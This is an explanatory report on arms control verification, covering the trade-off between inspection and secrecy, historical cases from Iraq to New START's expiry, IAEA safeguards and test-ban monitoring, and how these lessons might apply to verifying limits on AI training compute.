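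In this second condition, V is still 3. The right-hand side is the total value of the disputed issues, 10. The first term on the left-hand side is 1, the value the two states share in the current period. The other terms are what the monitoring state could get by using its new knowledge in a conflict and what the arming state could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If the sum is greater than 10, no settlement can give both states enough to keep them in the deal.

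The table applies both conditions to two imaginary countries. Inspectors detect cheating equally well in each, but the sites they visit in the second hold many more unrelated secrets.

| | Few secrets at the sites | Many secrets at the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting cheating | 60% | 60% |
| Monitoring state's value from conflict after inspections (X) | 6.3 | 7 |
| Arming state's value from the same conflict | 2.7 | 2 |
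| Expected loss from secret cheating | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Temptation to cheat secretly | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Left-hand side of the second condition (limit 10) | 9.81 | 10.44 |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

Inspections would deter secret cheating in both countries, but the deal fails in the second because the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping its promises. The arming state foresees this, so it refuses inspections even if it is willing to comply. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect, and find that a severe trade-off for either state can prevent a deal.

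### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors for years, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself rather than to protect weapons.

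American intelligence could not verify Iraq's disarmament without inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But inspections also threatened Saddam's life. The CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites linked to his security.

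Recordings of Saddam's meetings with senior officials are good evidence for this explanation, because the men were speaking in private. In them, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Koblentz found a good deal of evidence against the common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, and none for it. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt, but a refusal is weak evidence of guilt if an innocent government would also refuse.

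Coe and Vaynman go further and say that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is less certain. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into a presidential palace the following month, but the United States still invaded. Perhaps a few months of access could not make up for years of concealment. Or Washington may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, in which case better inspections would not have prevented the war.

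### The great powers between the wars

In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited the size and total tonnage of their large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty knew that a rival could exceed the limits slightly without being noticed, but expected to detect any large excess.

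The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Checking such limits would have required inspections, which France insisted on. The Allies knew inspections could work because they had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War.

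Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the Admiralty considered acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show that the promise was worthless. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

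These records fit the theory well because officials stated the trade-off at the time. Coe and Vaynman considered whether governments had instead tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, but found little sign of this in the official papers they read. The naval treaties were easy to monitor, but Germany and Japan still abandoned them after political changes at home.

### Three inspections or seven

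The superpowers recognised the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA considered how an agreement could reveal as much as possible about Soviet forces while protecting American secrets, and called these aims "largely contradictory". The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual surveillance flights as spying. But in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets. This suggests that it objected to what inspectors would see at home rather than to inspection itself.

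In the talks on a nuclear test ban, both sides accepted that inspectors might need to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, because seismic sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than technical findings.

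The difference of four visits could matter a great deal. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site. They would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and a 55 percent chance with seven. In practice, inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. But each visit would also take foreigners to another part of the Soviet Union. According to an American analysis from 1963, Moscow feared they would identify targets there for a surprise attack. Moscow also disliked having any authority on its soil that it did not control.

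The two sides could not agree on underground tests. The treaty they signed later that year covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

### How the superpowers avoided the problem

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their current levels, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants either. In 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I), the two countries accepted limits without inspections. They limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, rather than missiles because satellites could count launchers more reliably.

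Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, but it may have had other causes. In 1964 a freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, a disadvantage it had largely overcome by 1972. The missiles had also changed, as Vaynman showed in later work with Tristan Volpe.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was hard to verify because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. American negotiators at first asked for inspections anywhere at any time. As agreement neared, officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. Critics called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty limited inspectors' access and permitted sensors at a Soviet missile plant, which could distinguish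 banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the permitted missiles' design.

The Soviet leadership changed its mind too, but not only because of the sensors. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. Political leaders concluded that the armed forces were hiding their own failings more than secrets that protected the country. A state can therefore misjudge the trade-off, particularly if inspections would embarrass the people who assess their risks.

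The trade-off explains only part of the treaty's history. The Soviet delegation walked out of the first round of talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Europe. Much of Coe and Vaynman's evidence of Washington's doubts about inspections comes from 1987, so these doubts probably did not cause the earlier failure.

### Domestic politics and the pursuit of superiority

Coe and Vaynman's three cases come from rivalries that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure includes money the states would have spent regardless of their views on inspections. There are also other explanations for the lack of agreements besides the trade-off.

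Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decline of nuclear arms control partly on "domestic politics that punish compromise". Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely and how dangerous cheating is, so without the trade-off between transparency and security, a government could accept enough inspections to satisfy its most suspicious critics. This argument works well for politicians who sincerely doubt that they can catch a cheat, but it is weaker for those who would reject any treaty or who object to something inspections cannot fix. In 1997, for example, some American senators wanted to wait until Iran and North Korea had ratified the chemical weapons ban.

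Political upheaval can also help rivals agree to inspections. In her book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or a period of unrest makes a state's rivals less sure of its intentions. Rivals that were almost certain it would cheat now see some chance that it won't, so a deal with strong monitoring becomes worth the risk. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles at home, and in September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. She thinks this uncertainty probably helped the two sides reach their missile treaty.

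Some historians argue that American leaders believed in nuclear superiority and wanted limits mainly on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A state that values superiority may not want a fair agreement. Coe and Vaynman answer that even such a state should prefer a treaty that preserves its advantage without the expense of an arms race. Some agreements fit this description. Cameron (2020) cites Hedley Bull's view that the superpowers' accords of 1963 to 1972 served their joint interest in "the existing distribution of power".

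The reply assumes that states can always find a settlement that both prefer to conflict. In the model they can, because what they are dividing can be split in any proportion and conflict always destroys part of it. Real states may not be able to trade so easily. If one state expects a race to give it a lasting lead, and its rival has nothing of similar value to offer, the two are deadlocked, and the first state would refuse even inspections that revealed no secrets. A refusal therefore does not by itself show that the trade-off between verification and secrecy caused it.

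### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for some weapons than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two features of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, outsiders need more access to detect cheating.

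**Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Widely used technology is found in many places and near other valuable things, so inspectors are likely to learn more than they need.

The two researchers classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, and looked at what kinds of agreements followed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
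| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s long-range missiles sat in hardened silos at separate military sites, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think the missiles would have become easier to recognise even without better satellites. Vaynman's earlier work with Coe had instead explained SALT I by the improvement in satellites. Both changes probably helped, and we cannot tell from one case which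 mattered more.

Biotechnology became harder to inspect. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and a factory that contains one may also hold valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say biotechnology had few uses until the molecular biology revolution, which they date to 1953, and then spread through much of the economy. The only agreement they found for the most difficult category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 1991 the United States opposed stronger checks on compliance, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Daley adds that later negotiations on inspections also failed because of disputes over export controls and commercial secrets, so the technology was not the only obstacle.

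A comparison of two negotiations between the same governments in 1979 supports the theory better than most of the individual cases. In June the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement on long-range missiles, but their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Still, Vaynman and Volpe have only two cases in their easiest category and five in their hardest, and they classified the cases themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended.

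They expect AI to fall into the hardest category, because inspectors could tell whether a system was military only by examining its inner workings, and that access could expose many other secrets. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) similarly contrasts AI with missiles. Inspectors could identify a banned Soviet missile by the neutrons it gave off, but an AI model's code gives no outward sign of how the model will behave in a crisis.

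These arguments apply less directly to a limit on training compute. Inspectors would count operations on chips and would not have to predict what a model would do. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors and other components out of their data, so they did not test this case. If a compute threshold applied to all large training runs, inspectors would not need to separate military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but the ban would not have been viable if the vehicles were worth too much to the civilian economy. A broad compute limit would likewise be easier to check than a limit on military runs alone, but it would rule out more civilian uses.

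### Compliance data and the secrets in them

Checking a limit on training compute requires data from sensitive sites, even if the limit applies regardless of a model's purpose. Daley, writing for the national security website War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold. A joint secretariat would receive records of chip use and could ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation. A data centre is easier to see than a biological laboratory, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military work. To check the size of a run, a monitor might want to know the number of chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information could also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory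 trains models.

Daley argues that monitors must therefore be able to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected state must be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they were not meant to see. The missile sensors came close to meeting this requirement because they were used to answer a narrow question. Cryptographic checks on chips might do the same for training runs, but Daley considers them unproven against a determined government.

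Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party carry out the inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides must then trust it to report violations and to keep out their rival's spies. A state might not trust it to keep spies out, because the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq to spy.

Better data analysis can make the trade-off worse. Software that finds a hidden training run in power and network records can also help a rival learn more from an honest state's reports. The dates of successive reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures may show how reliable a country's data centres are. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment purchases, even a bare statement of compliance may help a rival estimate when the next AI model will be ready. In the model, better analysis raises both τ, the chance of detecting cheating,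 and X, the monitoring state's gain from what it learns. The inspected state also has to consider what future software could extract from the records it hands over now.

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. If a state protects its secrets by giving monitors less data, its rival is left with more doubt. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which puts the secrets at risk again.

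Better analysis could also make some inspections unnecessary. If a government could detect large training runs from satellite images, electricity use and chip sales alone, it might accept a limit without sending anyone into a data centre, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile silos in 1972. The monitored state would lose some secrets to this surveillance with or without an agreement, so the loss would give it no reason to refuse one.

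## How are nuclear agreements verified, and how often has cheating been caught?

States that accept nuclear inspections usually let inspectors count a few kinds of object and see little else. American and Russian inspectors counted missiles, bombers and warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna looks for nuclear explosions. A secret missile, a few kilograms of missing plutonium and an underground blast leave different traces, so a state that cheats has to hide each one differently.

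### Weapons and launchers

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning warheads on missiles that are ready to launch, plus one for each deployed bomber
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

The third limit guarded against breakout. Without it, either side could have kept large numbers of spare launchers and bombers outside the count, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

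To check these limits, the United States and Russia first exchanged databases of the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that such a declaration is useful even if it is false. If Russia reports a figure for every base, the United States may be able to disprove the declaration by visiting one base, whereas disproving a national total would require knowing about a large share of Russia's bases.

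Missiles also carried unique serial numbers listed in the database. If an inspector found a missile with no number, or with the number of a missile that should have been elsewhere, that would suggest a hidden stock. Each side notified the other when it moved weapons between bases. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, including one every time a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours.

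Both sides also used satellites, and they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. For that the two sides needed inspectors. Each could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight to places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges (Type Two). A Type One visit to a missile base went roughly like this:

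1. The hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it, after covering the warheads to hide everything except their number.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the result with the hosts' figure.

Inspectors could therefore open about ten missiles a year. If one missile in five carried more warheads than its owner declared, and the inspectors chose at random, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one violation within a year. If only one missile in fifty did, the chance would be 18 percent. A government could probably have hidden a few extra warheads, but these would have mattered little to a force of 1,550.

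Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side had to rely on satellites and spies to find any secret base. The INF Treaty had the same gap, but it banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one would prove a violation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to check that no banned missiles left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The negotiators of New START dropped this permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

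The 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Neither government would accept inspections that might help the other find its weapons just before a war.

### The end of New START

The two sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access. Russia then called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Egypt that November. In January 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance, the Arms Control Association reported.

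The following month President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He also wanted Britain and France to join arms control talks. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped sharing data. The United States called the suspension unlawful, then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

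American estimates soon became less certain. In January 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number. American officials could have been much more precise with Russia's declarations and a few visits to its bases.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. His proposal did not include verification, so some people doubted his good faith, according to the Congressional Research Service. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty"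 instead of extending the old one. His administration insists that China take part. China refuses because its arsenal, though it has grown to more than 600 warheads, is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

By late November 2026 the two governments had not replaced the treaty. Russian officials promised on 11 February to observe its central limits for as long as the United States did, according to Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed that talks should begin soon. But when reporters asked about a possible informal deal to keep the limits for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)).

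In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia had no dialogue on arms control and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have started "yesterday", DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

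Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines from space. Neither has the right to check what is inside the other's missiles, and both have reserve warheads they could add. The treaty's expiry also ended its ban on hiding weapons from satellites.

### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA concentrates on material because weapons-usable uranium and plutonium are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, and every power reactor produces some plutonium.

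Safeguards work like a bank audit. A state declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material each one holds, receives and ships. For each area of a plant, inspectors compare these records with what they measure:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken it, or the difference may be a measurement error.

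The agency uses two measures to decide how intensively to inspect. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one nuclear weapon. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should discover that this much is missing. The goal depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon, so that other governments still have time to respond.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
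|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics say that a skilled designer could make a bomb with an eighth to a half of these amounts, and that modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster than the agency assumed when it set the timeliness goals. To shorten the gap between visits, the agency makes some inspections of enrichment plants at short notice.

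Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take samples. Suppose a store has 100 containers and someone has removed 1 kg of plutonium from each of eight. If inspectors measure 25 containers at random, and always notice a missing kilogram, they have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight. To reach 99 percent, they would have to measure 43. The agency aims for 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material, because each further measurement adds less. This kind of sample would more often miss the removal of all 8 kg from one container, so inspectors also make quick, rough checks of many containers.

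Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. They also help at large plants, where measurement errors can be too large for the accounts alone to rule out the theft of one bomb's worth of material. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

### Undeclared sites

Under the standard safeguards agreements, which states began to sign in the early 1970s, inspectors checked declared facilities and had little power to look for undeclared ones. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant and that most states could not build one. Many governments also saw searches as an intolerable intrusion on their sovereignty.

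Iraq proved the first two assumptions wrong. Its secret programme, which came to light in 1991, had come close to producing a bomb, and some of the work took place in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The agency realised it already had powers it had not been using, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 its members also agreed on a model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to adopt.

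A state with an Additional Protocol must tell the agency about more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some restrictions, they can also wipe surfaces anywhere else in the country and test the wipes for particles of uranium or plutonium. Removing every particle is hard, so a sample can reveal work that stopped years earlier.

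Inspectors still need to know where to look, and Baker concludes that the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services, which choose what to share. Their governments also need the agency, because a finding by international inspectors persuades other countries more easily than an accusation from a rival.

Even with the extra powers, the agency can take years to reach a conclusion. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material or activities. Many other states had not adopted an Additional Protocol.

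### Nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is already working. The planned total is 337 facilities (321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories).

| Type of station | Number planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the air |
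| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at some stations radioactive gases |

Analysts locate explosions and earthquakes from the times at which their seismic waves reach different stations. They can often tell the two apart, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other. But they can't tell from seismic waves whether an explosion was nuclear. For that, they need radioactive traces, and they run weather models backwards to find where the traces came from.

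The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and took place when only part of the network existed. Seismic stations recorded it within minutes, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site.

Much smaller explosions can escape the network, as the American accusation against China over an event in 2020 showed. If the treaty were in force, members could send inspectors to look for radioactive material, underground cavities and aftershocks, provided at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council agreed. The older ban on tests in the atmosphere has one unsolved case, a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion, which an American satellite recorded over the ocean south of Africa in 1979. Experts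 still disagree about what caused it.

### Who got caught, and how

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Iran denies ever seeking a bomb. None of the seven acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member, but routine IAEA inspections exposed only North Korea. The table covers five of these cases and the one serious accusation of secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START or New START.

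| State | What it hid | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment during the 1980s | A defector and UN-backed inspections after the Gulf War, 1991 |
| North Korea | Plutonium separation | IAEA samples and American satellite images, 1992 |
| Iran | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | An exiled opposition group, August 2002; the United States, Britain and France, September 2009 |
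| Libya | Centrifuge equipment and a weapon design | American and British intelligence, a seizure of parts at sea in October 2003, and Libya's admission that December |
| Syria | A reactor at Dair Alzour | Israeli intelligence; Israel bombed it in September 2007, and the United States published evidence in April 2008 |
| Russia | A ground-launched cruise missile | American intelligence; the United States made a formal accusation in July 2014 |

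Safeguards missed the secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria because inspectors were checking declared material, and these states mostly built their programmes away from it. Baker finds no case of a state diverting a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq came close after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It planned to take highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded research reactors and make a bomb before anyone could react, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan.

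North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. Inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over a number of years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared.

No state is known to have built a secret enrichment plant or reactor while it had an Additional Protocol in force. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the protocol is voluntary and a government that plans to cheat can refuse it. The same selection problem affects studies of treaty membership. In Iran, inspectors used their wider powers to sample three undeclared places and found traces of processed uranium at all of them. They could confirm that something had happened there, but Iran's limited cooperation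 kept them from learning the details.

The INF case depended on flight tests. According to American officials, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range that the treaty banned for ground-launched missiles. The treaty permitted such a test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to a range below 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal on its own, so an observer had to connect the two to see that Russia had a banned weapon.

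Russia denied the charge. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Officials later dated the first tests to about 2008, so Russia may have had several years before the public accusation. Baker tentatively considers the American monitoring adequate.

A list of known cases can't show how many cheats went undetected. Baker thinks few states have secretly succeeded in building nuclear weapons, because a government gains little deterrence or prestige from a bomb that others don't know about. Secrets also tend to come out when leaders change. South Africa disclosed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These arguments apply less to research that never led to a weapon, or to small numbers of extra warheads in a large arsenal.

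### Caught but not stopped

North Korea tested its first bomb 14 years after inspectors discovered that its nuclear declaration was false. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze collapsed about eight years later, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. Governments had plenty of time to respond after detection, but they found no response that stopped the programme for good. War would have put millions of people in South Korea at risk, and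 China did not want North Korea to collapse.

In Syria, both detection and enforcement failed. Inspectors knew nothing of the reactor until Israel had destroyed it. They visited in June 2008 and found uranium particles. Syria said it had bought a large amount of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, for hospitals, but the shipping papers listed a different purpose. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. By then Syria was sliding into civil war, and the reactor no longer existed.

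Other governments responded more forcefully to Iran. The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to its main limits. Iran then openly expanded its enrichment and stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

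On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American bombers followed nine days later. Just before the attacks, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or roughly ten significant quantities. The attacks damaged the plants but also ended the access inspectors had used to track this uranium, and in the months that followed the IAEA could not verify where it was.

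The United States responded to the Russian missile with years of talks and then sanctions, but Russia kept it. The treaty had already stopped restraining Russia when the United States ended it by withdrawing in 2019. Russia evidently expected to gain more from the missile than it would lose from any retaliation, and better sensors could not have changed that judgement.

Libya gave up its programme soon after the seizure of its equipment. It had been talking to Britain and the United States since March 2003 and wanted an end to its isolation. The invasion of Iraq may also have frightened its leader. The seizure strengthened the case against Libya and added to the reasons its government already had to settle.

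### Agreements after a violation

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while disputes over earlier Soviet violations were still open. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) makes this point in reply to some American analysts, who argue that a government should deal with past violations before it signs a new agreement with the violator. The Soviet Union had broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It had also developed a new missile and encrypted test data in violation of the 1979 SALT II agreement, which the United States had signed but never ratified.

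The radar delayed the next treaty. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude START until the Soviet Union had dealt with the violation. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar, and the two sides signed START in 1991. So negotiations may continue after a violation, but the violator may have to make a concession before they conclude.

Egel and Vaynman also doubt that one state's cheating encourages others to follow. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, did not lead to a rush for nuclear weapons. They add that a treaty can be worth keeping after a violation because of the information it provides. The Open Skies Treaty allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. The United States had complained about Russia's conduct under the treaty since at least 2010, but still used information from the flights when Russia intervened in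 Ukraine in 2014. Egel and Vaynman therefore favour penalties that keep a treaty in force, such as the sanctions that other members could restore under the 2015 Iran agreement.

Their evidence comes from prominent cases, and rivals who sign a treaty despite a violation may want it more than others do. Recent events only partly fit their argument. The United States left the INF Treaty because of Russian cheating but extended New START with Russia in 2021. In 2026, some members of Congress cited Russian violations as a reason for caution about new limits, although the Trump administration emphasized China's absence more.

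### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, invited about 60 practitioners, researchers and students to a two-day analysis of its database of arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, used the database to score the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score gives the most weight (2) to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors get, followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover (1.5). The inspectors' independence and provisions for national technical means count for less.

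| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but has weak verification, while the Open Skies Treaty scored above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks from the other, whereas agreements with many members tend to have weaker checks even on equally dangerous weapons.

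The gap depends on a scoring system that the researchers devised quickly, and some of its results are odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers from its leading members enter any station at any time, yet it scored slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The scores also reflect what states agreed to rather than what they did, so New START ranks second although no inspections took place under it in its last five years.

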